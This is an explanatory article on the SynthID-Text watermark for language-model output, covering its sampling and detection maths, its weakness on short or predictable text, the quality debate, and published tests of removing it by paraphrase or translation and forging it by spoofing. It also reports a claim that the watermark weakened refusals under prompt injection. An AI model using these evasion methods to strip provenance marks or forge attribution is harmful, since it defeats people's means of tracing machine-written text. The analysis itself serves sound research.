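# Limitations and criticisms of SynthID-Text, the text watermark of Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues

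## How SynthID-Text marks and detects text

SynthID-Text watermarks text written by a large language model by steering the model's choice among plausible words. Anyone with the secret key can later estimate, from the text alone, whether that model wrote it. A reader without the key sees ordinary prose with no hidden characters. Google uses SynthID-Text in its chatbot Gemini.

Dathathri, See and colleagues described SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature on 23 October 2024. Nearly all of the paper's 24 authors were at Google DeepMind, whose *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) names Sumanth Dathathri and Pushmeet Kohli as the project's leaders. The team wanted a watermark practical for a large commercial service, which meant preserving text quality, allowing accurate detection and adding almost no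 computation. The paper rejects two alternatives as insufficient on their own. A provider could store everything its model writes and search that record for matches, but this would somewhat reduce users' privacy. It could also use a post hoc detector, a classifier that judges from style whether a machine wrote a text, but such classifiers perform unevenly and may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than other writers.

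### Where the watermark enters

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and a sampling procedure draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Some settings change the probabilities before the draw. For example, a lower "temperature" concentrates them on the most likely tokens. The entropy of the resulting probabilities measures how uncertain the draw is. It is high when many tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain.

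SynthID-Text changes only how the next token is drawn from the model's probabilities, so the model needs no retraining. It applies the watermark after temperature and similar settings have adjusted those probabilities. The scheme consists of a random seed generator, a sampling algorithm and a scoring function. Dathathri and colleagues took the seed generator from earlier watermarks, but their sampling algorithm, Tournament sampling, is new.

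The seed comes from a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking number but always returns the same number for the same input. Here the input is the last four tokens and the watermarking key. Because the seed depends on nothing else, a detector with the key can recompute it for every position in a finished text without the model or the user's prompt.

The seed determines the g-values, the pseudorandom scores that each token in the vocabulary gets in each layer of the tournament. In the usual version, each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 layers in most experiments, so each candidate token has 30 bits, which change when the four tokens before it change.

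### A tournament worked by hand

With *m* layers and two competitors per match, the sampler draws 2<sup>*m*</sup> candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first-layer g-value advances, and the sampler breaks ties at random. The sampler then pairs the winners and compares their second-layer g-values, and so on until one token is left.

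For example, suppose SynthID-Text uses two layers, which need four candidates. The text so far is "The lecture was rather", and only four words can come next. The table gives the model's probability for each word, the g-values under one seed, and each word's probability after each layer.

| Word | Model's probability | g₁ | g₂ | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
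| dry | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| slow | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| long | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Suppose the sampler draws each word once and pairs "dull" with "dry" and "slow" with "long". In the first layer, "dry" beats "dull" 1 to 0, and "slow" beats "long" by the same score. The final uses the second-layer values, where "slow" has a 1 and "dry" has a 0, so the model writes "slow".

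That is one possible draw. The last two columns cover all of them, and they come from a formula that *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) sets out for the tournament with two competitors:

$$p_\ell(w) = p_{\ell-1}(w)\,\bigl[\,1 + g_\ell(w) - q_\ell\,\bigr]$$

Here $p_{\ell-1}(w)$ is the probability of word *w* before layer ℓ, $g_\ell(w)$ is its g-value in that layer, and $q_\ell$ is the total probability, before that layer, of all words whose g-value is 1. In the example, $q$ is 0.5 in both layers, so each layer multiplies a word's probability by 1.5 if its g-value is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 0. The probability of "slow" rises from 20% to 45% because its g-value is 1 in both layers.

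Such a formula also makes thirty layers feasible. A literal tournament of that depth would need more than a billion candidates for every token, but an implementation can instead update the whole list of probabilities thirty times. On Google's small open model Gemma 7B, Dathathri and colleagues measured a slowdown of 0.57%, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds per token.

### What "non-distortionary" promises

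Dathathri and colleagues call this version non-distortionary in a narrow sense. Averaged over the random seeds, each token keeps exactly the probability that the model gave it. This seed more than doubles the chance of "slow", but another would have favoured "dull" or "long". A word's g-value is 1 half the time, so $g_\ell(w)$ and $q_\ell$ both average ½, and the bracket therefore averages 1. Since each layer uses fresh bits, the same holds after thirty layers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes a version of the method for Anthropic's own models, makes the same point without mathematics, stating that the choice of word is still random and only the source of the randomness has changed.

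SynthID-Text preserves each word's average probability only if each match has exactly two competitors. Using three or more, which Dathathri and colleagues call the distortionary configuration, strengthens the watermark but shifts the averages. For example, suppose a single layer chooses between one word at 90% and another at 10%. With two competitors per match, the likelier word stays at 90% on average, but with three it falls to 88.2%, because the rarer word gains more when its bit is 1 than it loses when its bit is 0. Google chose the non-distortionary, two-competitor configuration for Gemini after a live test in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers similarly.

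A guarantee that holds for each token on average over seeds does not by itself cover a whole passage. If the same four tokens occur twice in one answer, they produce the same seed, which favours the same words and can push a model into repetitive loops. SynthID-Text prevents this with repeated context masking. It records the four-token contexts it has already used and, when one recurs, samples the next token without the watermark. This extends the guarantee to the complete response. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) left such masking out of their main tests in *TextSeal*, a Meta paper on a rival watermark, reasoning that contexts of three or more tokens seldom repeat.

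In most of the Nature experiments, the list lasts for only one response. A second answer to the same prompt starts with an empty list and uses the same seeds, so answers to one prompt resemble each other more than they would without the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of diversity. Keeping the list for more responses would reduce the loss but leave more tokens unmarked. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem behind this trade-off, which is that masking over the last *K* responses preserves the joint distribution of only *K* responses.

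### Reading the mark back

Detection runs the first half of the procedure again. The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes each seed from the key and the four preceding tokens, and looks up the g-values of the tokens that actually appear. The simplest statistic is the mean score:

$$\text{Score}(x) = \frac{1}{mT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$$

In this formula, *x* is the text, *T* is the number of tokens in it, and *m* is the number of layers. The token at position *t* is $x_t$, the seed at that position is $r_t$, and $g_\ell(x_t, r_t)$ is the token's g-value in layer ℓ. The double sum adds all the g-values, each 0 or 1, and dividing by *mT* gives the share that are 1.

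Someone who writes without the key has no way of preferring tokens with high g-values, so the bits of a human text behave like tosses of a fair coin and the score settles near 0.5. He, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, frame detection as a test of exactly this hypothesis. A watermarked text scores higher. At the position in the worked example the expected average is about 0.71, against 0.55 for an unwatermarked draw from the same four words. (The second figure is not exactly 0.5 because it belongs to one particular seed; over many seeds it averages 0.5.)

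Real margins are much thinner because most positions offer less choice than that one, but detection doesn't need a wide margin. A text of 200 tokens with 30 layers gives 6,000 bits. If these were independent fair coin tosses, their mean would have a standard deviation of about 0.0065, and only one unwatermarked text in a hundred would score above roughly 0.515. Repeated phrases make the bits somewhat less independent, because each repetition produces the same bits.

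The plain mean loses information by weighting all layers equally. Each layer uses up some of the available entropy, so later layers leave a weaker watermark signal. A weighted mean corrects for this by giving early layers more weight, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains.

The Bayesian detector learns from watermarked and unwatermarked examples and estimates the probability that a text carries the mark. According to *MirrorMark* (2026), it has to learn how often the two tokens in a match had different g-values, judging from the values in earlier layers. A match between tokens with equal g-values leaves no evidence, and the finished text does not show which tokens competed. Dathathri and colleagues used this detector for their main results. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which announced Google's release of the code through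 Hugging Face's software library, tells developers to train a detector for each watermarking configuration and recommends at least 10,000 examples.

### How to judge a detector

Any detection statistic needs a threshold above which a text counts as watermarked. Lowering the threshold catches more watermarked texts but also wrongly flags more human-written ones. The true-positive rate is the share of watermarked texts that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that it wrongly flags. Neither rate is meaningful alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate, so researchers fix the false-positive rate and report the true-positive rate at that level.

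Dathathri and colleagues mostly fix the false positive rate at 1%. Their unwatermarked texts were human answers to 10,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that call for explanations of several sentences. They scored these answers, set an empirical threshold that only the top 1% exceeded, and counted how many watermarked answers to questions of the same kind scored above it. They also describe scores that yield a p-value, and with it a theoretical guarantee on false positives, but they did not rely on that guarantee in their experiments.

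A false positive rate of 1%, applied to 10,000 essays by human students, means about 100 false accusations. If another 500 essays are watermarked and the detector catches 90% of them, it flags 550 essays in total, 18% of which were written by humans. That share rises when fewer essays are watermarked, even if both error rates stay the same. A school would want a far stricter threshold than the one in most of the published comparisons, but a stricter threshold also misses more watermarked essays.

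The paper offers a partial solution by letting the detector return "uncertain" for middling scores. The detector can then reach a true-positive rate of 95% at a false-positive rate of 1% on the remaining texts. How many remain depends on how long and how varied the texts are.

By this measure, Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text outperformed Gumbel sampling, the leading earlier non-distortionary method, with the widest gap at low temperatures. But Sander and colleagues, whose TextSeal builds on Gumbel sampling, cite a large 2025 comparison in which Gumbel sampling gave the best balance of detectability and quality. They also report stronger detection for TextSeal than for SynthID-Text.

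### The limits the authors stated

Dathathri and colleagues write that watermarks of this kind "do not offer a complete solution" to detecting machine-written text, because detection depends on the text's entropy and length. When the model assigns almost all the probability to one token, nearly every candidate in the tournament is that token, so the g-values have little effect on the choice. Detection also requires enough text, because each token adds only a little evidence.

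Editing the text weakens the watermark, and so does paraphrasing by another language model, though Dathathri and colleagues add that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. Google DeepMind had warned more bluntly, in its announcement five months before the paper, that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID-Text is also vulnerable to deliberate attack. An adversary may learn the key's pattern from the model's outputs ("stealing"), use it to produce text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model ("spoofing"), or remove the watermark from marked text ("scrubbing"). They call this an area of ongoing research.

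SynthID-Text marks text only when the company running the model applies it, so detecting text from providers that do not take part requires another method. Open-source models are even harder to cover, because anyone can run a copy and nobody can make them turn the watermark on.

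## Short, factual and predictable text, and the cost of a stronger mark

SynthID-Text can mark a text only where the model has a choice of words. A single layer of the tournament shows how much choice the watermark needs.

### One layer, worked through

Suppose the sampler draws two candidates, and every word's g-value is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If both draws give the same word, that word wins and its g-value averages ½. If they give different words, the winner has a 1 unless both words have a 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so its g-value averages ¾. The chance of drawing the same word twice is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σp². Weighting the two cases gives

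$$E[g] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum p^2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\Bigl(1-\sum p^2\Bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\Bigl(1-\sum p^2\Bigr)$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Haste, Less Speed*, give the same formula and show that the entropy of the choice limits the winner's average. Unwatermarked text averages ½, so the signal comes entirely from the second term. For a 50/50 choice, the winner averages 0.625. If one word has 99% of the probability and another has 1%, Σp² is 0.9802 and the winner averages about 0.505. Even when the probability is spread over many words, the average cannot exceed 0.75.

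The detector has to distinguish these averages from chance. Over *T* tokens of unwatermarked text, the mean of the g-values has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*T*, and only 1% of texts score above roughly 0.5 + 1.163/√*T*. The average score of watermarked text made entirely of 50/50 choices reaches that threshold at about 87 tokens. With 99/1 choices, it takes about 55,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Even at those lengths, about half of the watermarked texts score below the threshold, because only their average has reached it.

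This illustration uses one layer. Thirty layers give thirty bits per token and lower both numbers considerably, but the gap between them remains very wide.

Real text mixes tokens the model can choose with tokens that are forced. If one token in five is a 50/50 choice and the rest are forced, the signal is a fifth as strong as in text where every token is such a choice, and the text must be 25 times as long, about 2,200 tokens. That text contains more than 430 choices, though 87 would be enough without the forced tokens, which add noise to the score but no signal. A detector could skip the forced tokens, but it would need to run a language model to find them. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Meta tested such a filter on rephrased text, and the typical gain in detection never exceeded 20%.

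### Why more layers stop helping

Each layer works with the choice left by the previous one. In the 50/50 example, both words have the same g-value in the first layer half the time, and nothing changes. Otherwise, one word rises to 75% and the other drops to 25%. Less choice remains on average, so the expected g-value falls from 0.625 in the first layer to 0.609 in the second and 0.597 in the third. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a layer of any non-distortionary watermark never increases entropy on average.

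Beyond a certain number of layers, adding more stops improving detection. On 250-token passages from Mistral 7B, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, SynthID-Text caught 85.5% of watermarked texts with 25 layers and 83.2% with 30. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the detection rate stayed near 88% from 20 layers onwards. When Chen and colleagues weakened every layer by mixing a fifth of the previous probabilities back in, the 30-layer rates rose to 87.4% on Mistral and 90.5% on Llama, because the early layers left more choice for the later ones.

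No arrangement of layers can give a model more choice of tokens than it already has. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models are usually more certain of the next token, and that training on human ratings of answers can reduce entropy further. Meta's rephrasing experiments, which used Gumbel sampling instead of SynthID-Text, include an extreme case. When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote short programs, the detector caught practically none of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, at any of the three temperatures tested.

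### Length, temperature and the "uncertain" verdict

Dathathri and colleagues tested three open models at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 and found that detection improves with longer text and higher temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the watermark cannot be added. Settings also matter in deployed products. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or related settings that cut off unlikely tokens.

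Two outside tests of the non-distortionary version measured the effect of text length. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, gave two models open-ended questions and scored the answers with the plain mean. Chen and colleagues used prompts from C4, a large collection of web pages.

| Test | Model | False-positive rate | Detected, shorter texts | Detected, longer texts |
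|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemecek and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 39% at 200 tokens | 59% at 400 tokens |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 39% at 200 tokens | 56% at 400 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 75% at 150 tokens | 94% at 250 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 0.1% | 73% at 150 tokens | 92% at 250 tokens |

The second pair of results is far better, even though the texts were shorter and the threshold was stricter. The most likely reason is that those models had more freedom in what to write, although differences in the models and sampling settings may also contribute. A detection rate for SynthID-Text is hard to interpret without knowing the model, the prompts and the length of the text.

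Dathathri and colleagues reach a 95% true-positive rate by letting the detector abstain, but that rate covers only the texts that get a verdict. If the detector abstained on 40% of watermarked texts, catching 95% of the rest would mean catching 57% of all of them. Abstaining is useful because it protects people from accusations based on weak evidence, but it doesn't help detect the short and predictable texts that the watermark barely changed.

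### Facts, proofreading and code

Google DeepMind acknowledged this limit when it announced the text watermark in May 2024. It wrote that the watermark works best on long and varied responses, such as essays, theatre scripts or variations on an email. It said the watermark is less effective on factual prompts, like asking for the capital of France or for a recitation of a Wordsworth poem. Length alone isn't enough, because a faithful recitation may run to hundreds of tokens, nearly all of them fixed in advance.

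Anthropic gave a similar account in August 2026, when it explained its own version of the method. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", only "Mathematica" is right, so the watermark has no choice of words to influence. The same is true of the number after "2 + 2 =".

Proofreading leaves little room for the mark, even when the text is long and the topic open, because the person has already chosen nearly all the words. Anthropic says that only the corrections can carry the mark, and that there may be too few of them to detect. By the one-layer arithmetic, 20 corrected tokens in a 1,000-token essay would raise the expected score from 0.5 to only 0.5025, even if each were a 50/50 choice, while the 1% threshold is about 0.537. Heavier editing leaves more room for the mark, because the model makes new choices in every sentence it rewrites.

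The watermark is harder to detect in code because syntax leaves little choice and many programs are short. Anthropic says code generally carries less of the watermark than other text, and that comments offer more room for it. Nemecek and colleagues tested 364 programming problems and found detection close to guessing. Given one watermarked and one unwatermarked sample, the detector scored the watermarked one higher 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 78% to 82% for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

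### Paying for a stronger mark

The distortionary configuration, which has three or more competitors in each match, gives a provider a stronger signal. In the one-layer case, three competitors raise the expected g-value of a 50/50 choice from 0.625 to 0.6875 and reduce the length needed from 87 tokens to 39. For the 99/1 choice, the length falls from about 55,000 tokens to about 25,000, which is still impractical. The 1% word also appears more often, 1.24% of the time on average. That word may be a fresher synonym in an essay, but in a date or a line of code it is more likely to be a mistake.

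Dathathri and colleagues measured the loss of quality by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. A stronger mark still reduces quality, but they found a better trade-off between the two than with Soft Red List, an earlier method that directly raises the probability of a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary.

Raising the temperature also strengthens the watermark signal, with a similar loss of quality. In Meta's rephrasing tests, again with Gumbel sampling, moving an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from a temperature of 1.0 to 1.4 raised detection of its working programs from 3% to 29%, but lowered the share of programs that passed their tests from 92% to 71%.

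### Does the default setting harm the text?

The main evidence that the watermark doesn't reduce text quality comes from Google's live test. Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Over about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. Dathathri and colleagues also had raters compare watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side, for grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. The raters showed no significant preference on any of these five criteria.

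As a control, Nemecek and colleagues generated a second unwatermarked answer to each question from a different random seed, to measure how much two ordinary runs differ. The watermark changed perplexity by 0.3% on both models, while a new seed alone changed it by 1.5% on one model and not at all on the other. A language model used as a judge chose watermarked and unwatermarked answers almost equally often.

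In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a model should choose "bananas" over "pineapple" only because "bananas" fits better. Since a watermark sometimes makes the worse word more likely, he concludes that it "must make text worse".

That last step fails for the non-distortionary version. A model without a watermark also writes its second choice in some share of its answers, and the watermark leaves that share unchanged on average. Gruber is in effect comparing the watermarked model with one that always writes its most likely word, which could not carry this watermark. Daniel Jalkut argues in Bitsplitting's *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* that all the candidates are acceptable choices for the model, so a nudge is as likely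 to improve the writing as to spoil it. Gruber later acknowledged that the watermark might be harmless but thought this "highly unlikely".

His criticism of the measurements is stronger. Hardly anyone gives a chatbot a thumbs-down over a minor word choice, such as which fruit it names, so the Gemini ratings could miss a small decline in style. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* extends the complaint to the side-by-side study, asking why the raters were not people who care about writing, though its writer objects to machine-written prose in general, watermarked or not. The case that the watermark is harmless rests more on mathematical results about averages than on the ratings.

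### One key, many answers

The non-distortionary guarantee averages over all random seeds, but a provider with one key gets only one seed for each four-token context. In *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026), which builds on the same tournament, Park, Park and colleagues state that their single-token guarantee does not cover the probabilities under one fixed key. Those probabilities can change greatly. If two words start at 50% each, thirty layers usually leave one with nearly all the probability, and the key and context determine which one.

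For a single answer this is mostly harmless. Before anyone picks the key, each possible answer is as likely as it would have been without the watermark. The user may get a different answer from the one they would otherwise have received, but it is as likely to be better as worse.

A watermarked model's second answer to a prompt tends to resemble its first, because the same seeds push both towards the same words. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, quotes a warning in the Nature paper's supplement that this loss of diversity could hurt systems that generate many answers and keep the best. It would also affect a writer who presses "retry" for a fresh phrasing, or a developer who asks a question several times and trusts the most common answer, because the repeated answers are less independent than they look. Keyvan also reports a small test by the consultant Natzir Turrado,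 who asked a watermarked open model five times for an account of a trip to a coastal town. Four of the answers opened almost identically, while the unwatermarked model's openings varied more. Five answers are too few to measure the effect, but they illustrate it. The human studies of quality rated single responses, so they could not have detected the loss of diversity.

A fixed key also matters for the most serious claim about harm, which comes from Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* (September 2026). *The Provenance Tax* reports that, in tests on six models, non-distortionary SynthID-Text changed whether AI agents (systems in which a model acts through tools, such as file search or email) called their tools correctly. It also reports weaker refusals of harmful requests under prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into the material a model reads. Lasso sells security products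 for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such risks.

Two runs of the same model can disagree even without a watermark. If a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time, two ordinary runs will disagree in 32% of pairs. Counting disagreements between watermarked and unwatermarked runs therefore can't show harm by itself. Lasso mainly compares the watermark with a change of temperature, which altered behaviour less than the watermark did on some models. But a small temperature change can leave most of the random draws the same, whereas a watermark replaces them, so even a harmless watermark could look worse. A fairer comparison is with a second unwatermarked run that uses a new seed, as in the test by Nemecek and colleagues.

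Lasso's finding that the effect varies with the key is harder to dismiss, because a watermark that is neutral on average across keys would be expected to be biased under any single key. Nemecek and colleagues may have seen something similar in code. The Llama model solved 60.7% of problems with the watermark and 63.8% without it, a larger drop than their seed control could explain, while Gemma's score did not fall. Refusals could be especially vulnerable. If a chat system puts the same few tokens before every reply, the first word of every reply gets the same seed, and an unlucky key could repeatedly tilt it towards compliance. Running the refusal and tool-call tests under many keys, each against a reseeded control, would show how often that happens, and a provider could run them on its own key before using it.

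## Rewriting, translation and forgery

Changing a word in a watermarked text damages the watermark in that word and in the unedited words just after it, because each g-value depends on a token and the four tokens before it.

### What one changed word does

For example, an editor might replace "old" with "stone" in the sentence "The council closed the old bridge after heavy rain last week". Each word counts as one token in this example.

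| Word | Four words before it, after the edit | g-values |
|---|---|---|
| stone | The council closed the | new (new word) |
| bridge | council closed the stone | new (new seed) |
| after | closed the stone bridge | new (new seed) |
| heavy | the stone bridge after | new (new seed) |
| rain | stone bridge after heavy | new (new seed) |
| last | bridge after heavy rain | unchanged |

One replacement has changed the scores of five positions. The new bits are random, so they pull the text's average score back towards 0.5.

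Suppose an editor replaces a share *e* of the tokens, scattered at random. A position keeps its original g-values only if its own token and the four before it all survive, which has the probability

$$(1-e)^5$$

If 10% of the tokens are replaced, 59% of positions keep their scores. That share falls to 33% when 20% are replaced and to 17% when 30% are. The signal shrinks by the same factor, so the text would have to be about 3, 9 or 35 times as long, respectively, to give equally strong evidence. Clustered edits do less harm, since rewriting five words in a row disturbs nine positions, while five isolated changes can disturb 25. A long essay with one rewritten paragraph may therefore stay detectable even though the same number of changes spread over every sentence would hide the watermark.

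### Paraphrase

Dathathri and colleagues tested paraphrased text in the supplement to their paper. They found that the AUC fell to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens, according to Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

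An AUC of 0.7 can mean very little detection at a strict threshold. If the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this AUC catches about 6% of watermarked texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 1% at a rate of 0.1%. Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich criticised the AUC as a poor measure for realistic uses and pointed out that the supplementary test did not check the quality of the paraphrases.

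An evaluation published in December 2024 was one of the first outside tests of SynthID-Text under attack. The researchers watermarked a local copy of Llama 2 7B, generated texts of about 1,000 tokens, and set the detector's false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000. They counted a removal only if the result also scored as a good paraphrase on an automatic measure of meaning. An off-the-shelf paraphraser, used without any knowledge of the watermark, succeeded more than 90% of the time. The same tool had succeeded 2% and 26% of the time on two earlier watermarks. Attackers who first studied the watermarked model's outputs came close to 100% on SynthID-Text, a small improvement over the off-the-shelf tool.

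Rewriting also removes the watermark from most text generated by newer models. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SynthID-Text on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from web pages, the mean score and a target false-positive rate of 1%. The detector caught 93% to 99% of the texts before any editing. Rewriting by a language model removed the watermark from 81% to 97% of the detected texts, and a specialised paraphraser removed it from 69% to 85%. The paraphraser removed it less often than in the Zurich tests, and the looser threshold probably explains part of the difference.

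Other watermarks also did badly in this comparison. Plain rewriting removed the Soft Red List watermark from 67–88% of the texts in which it had been detected, and removed another watermark, designed to preserve the model's probabilities, from 92–100%. Results also varied with the choice of prompts. On a set of general instructions, the detector found the watermark in only 113 of 200 SynthID-Text outputs from two of the models before rewriting, and rewriting removed it from 112 of those 113.

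*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), a study of whether a court could rely on watermarks, reported even weaker detection before paraphrasing. Its detector recognised only 20% of the watermarked texts and returned "uncertain" for the rest, while wrongly flagging 5.4% of human texts. After paraphrasing, 58 of the 59 texts it had recognised no longer received a positive result. Both this study and Li and colleagues used an open-source version of SynthID-Text from a research toolkit called MarkLLM. Google's own detector may perform differently on Gemini's text, particularly before paraphrasing, where the two studies' results differ widely.

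Dathathri and colleagues remark that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. This serves as a defence, because few people would remove the mark if doing so ruined the text. Li and colleagues checked this by having a language model rate the quality of the edited texts. On the web prompts, with two of the models, rewriting removed the mark from 178 of 192 detected texts, and 170 of those 178 also met the quality standard. A different attack, which edited individual tokens, removed the mark from 186 of 191 texts, but only 49 of the results met the standard. The defence therefore works against crude edits but not against a competent rewrite. No independent human judges rated the texts.

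Paraphrasing deliberately changes the wording significantly. This matters to a publisher tracing an exact passage, but much less to a teacher who wants to know whether the student worked out the argument, because a paraphrase keeps the argument.

Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) prove in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* that the mean score's detection rate eventually falls as tournament layers are added. An attacker could exploit this weakness by repeatedly querying the watermarked model, but not if they had only a finished text.

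### Lighter edits, pasted passages and a proposed repair

Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, tried four kinds of change on text from a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. They used 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each, and tested SynGuard, their proposed repair, under the same conditions.

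| Change to the text | SynthID-Text: true positives / false positives | F1 | SynGuard: true positives / false positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 0% | 1.00 | 99.5% / 0% | 1.00 |
| Synonyms, up to 70% of words | 82% / 3.5% | 0.88 | 96% / 3% | 0.97 |
| Pasted into ten times as much human text | 99.5% / 53% | 0.79 | 98.5% / 22.5% | 0.89 |
| Light paraphrase | 89.5% / 23% | 0.84 | 90% / 5% | 0.92 |
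| Translated into Chinese and back | 67.5% / 22.5% | 0.71 | 68% / 7% | 0.78 |

F1 combines the true-positive rate with the share of flagged texts that are watermarked. Han and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the best F1 for each attack, which is why the false-positive rates vary so much. When half the texts are watermarked, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, so the 0.71 after translation is only a little better. A detector that wrongly flags 23% of unwatermarked texts would be useless for judging student essays.

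The synonym result is surprisingly good. If 70% of the tokens had really been replaced at random, only 0.2% of positions would have kept their scores, and the detector should have found almost nothing. Many of the replacements probably changed nothing, because Han and colleagues used a language model to fill each gap with the most likely word in context, which is often the original word. The 70% is best read as an upper limit on the share of tokens that changed, so the result doesn't show that SynthID-Text can survive such heavy substitution.

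Pasting watermarked text into a human-written document dilutes the watermark signal but leaves the g-values of the pasted tokens intact, except for the first few after a join. When a document contains ten human-written tokens for each watermarked one, its average score is only an eleventh as far from 0.5 as that of the watermarked text alone. A detector could recover some of this signal by scoring shorter passages separately, though each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm.

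SynGuard combines SynthID-Text's tournament with an earlier watermark called Semantic Invariant Robust, or SIR. SIR bases its preference for the next token on the meaning of the preceding text, so a rewrite that keeps the meaning should keep many of the same preferences. Han and colleagues report that SynGuard raises F1 by 11.1% on average. In explaining why it works, they concede that a rewrite can reduce the SynthID-Text part of the score to chance. Detection then depends on the SIR part, which has 70% of the weight in their chosen setting.

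SynGuard's repair is limited. After translation through Chinese, it improves on SynthID-Text by producing fewer false positives, but its true-positive rate is almost the same. Generating and checking a text took 12.9 seconds with SynGuard, compared with 6.1 seconds with SynthID-Text. SynGuard also adds a watermark bias directly to the model's scores for each token, so it generally loses the non-distortionary guarantee.

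*SAMark* (2026) presents another watermark tied to meaning and uses SynthID-Text as a comparison. At a false-positive rate of 1%, SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99–100% before editing to 23–59% after it, depending on the attack and the data. Under a stronger series of rewrites, it fell further, from 23.8% to 10.4%, while SAMark's rate stayed nearly constant. These figures come from a paper proposing a rival method, but they are consistent with the other tests in the direction and rough size of the loss.

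### Translation

A watermark can meet a foreign language in two ways. The model may write in that language, or someone may translate its answer afterwards.

SynthID-Text works as usual when a model generates text directly in another language, because tournament sampling uses only tokens and their probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues report that it performs consistently across languages. They count this as an advantage over post hoc detectors, which do poorly on languages missing from their training data.

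Translating a finished text replaces nearly every token. The detector then computes different seeds from the new contexts, and the g-values return to chance levels. Apart from coincidence, only an untranslated run of at least five tokens, such as a long name or a quotation, can still retain any of the original watermark.

Most experiments translate the text into another language and back. This probably understates how much a single translation weakens the watermark, because translating back can restore some of the original phrases. In tests by Han and colleagues, the detector still identified 76% of texts translated through Italian and 71.5% of those translated through Japanese, with false-positive rates of 11% and 3% respectively. Of the four languages tested, Chinese gave the worst result and French fell in between.

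The choice of translation software may matter more than the language. When Han and colleagues translated SynGuard's output into Chinese and back, F1 was 0.78 with a small open translation model and 0.93 with Google Translate. They conclude that poorer translation damages the watermark more. A good translator probably returns wording closer to the original, which would preserve more of the contexts.

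Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied translation in more depth in *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, but they tested four other watermarks, so their detection rates don't show how detectable SynthID-Text is after translation. Their account of how people use chatbots still applies. Someone may ask a question in English, translate the answer into Arabic or Indonesian, and tidy up the result. That person can erase a watermark without intending to, or even knowing it was there.

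### Forgery

Spoofing could falsely attribute a defamatory or dangerous text to a model. An attacker who doesn't have the key has to learn how it affects the model's output from watermarked answers.

In the ETH tests, forgery attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against two earlier watermarks, but only 4% of the time against SynthID-Text. The attacker learned from 30,000 watermarked answers of 800 tokens each. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated the text as high quality and the detector identified it as watermarked at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

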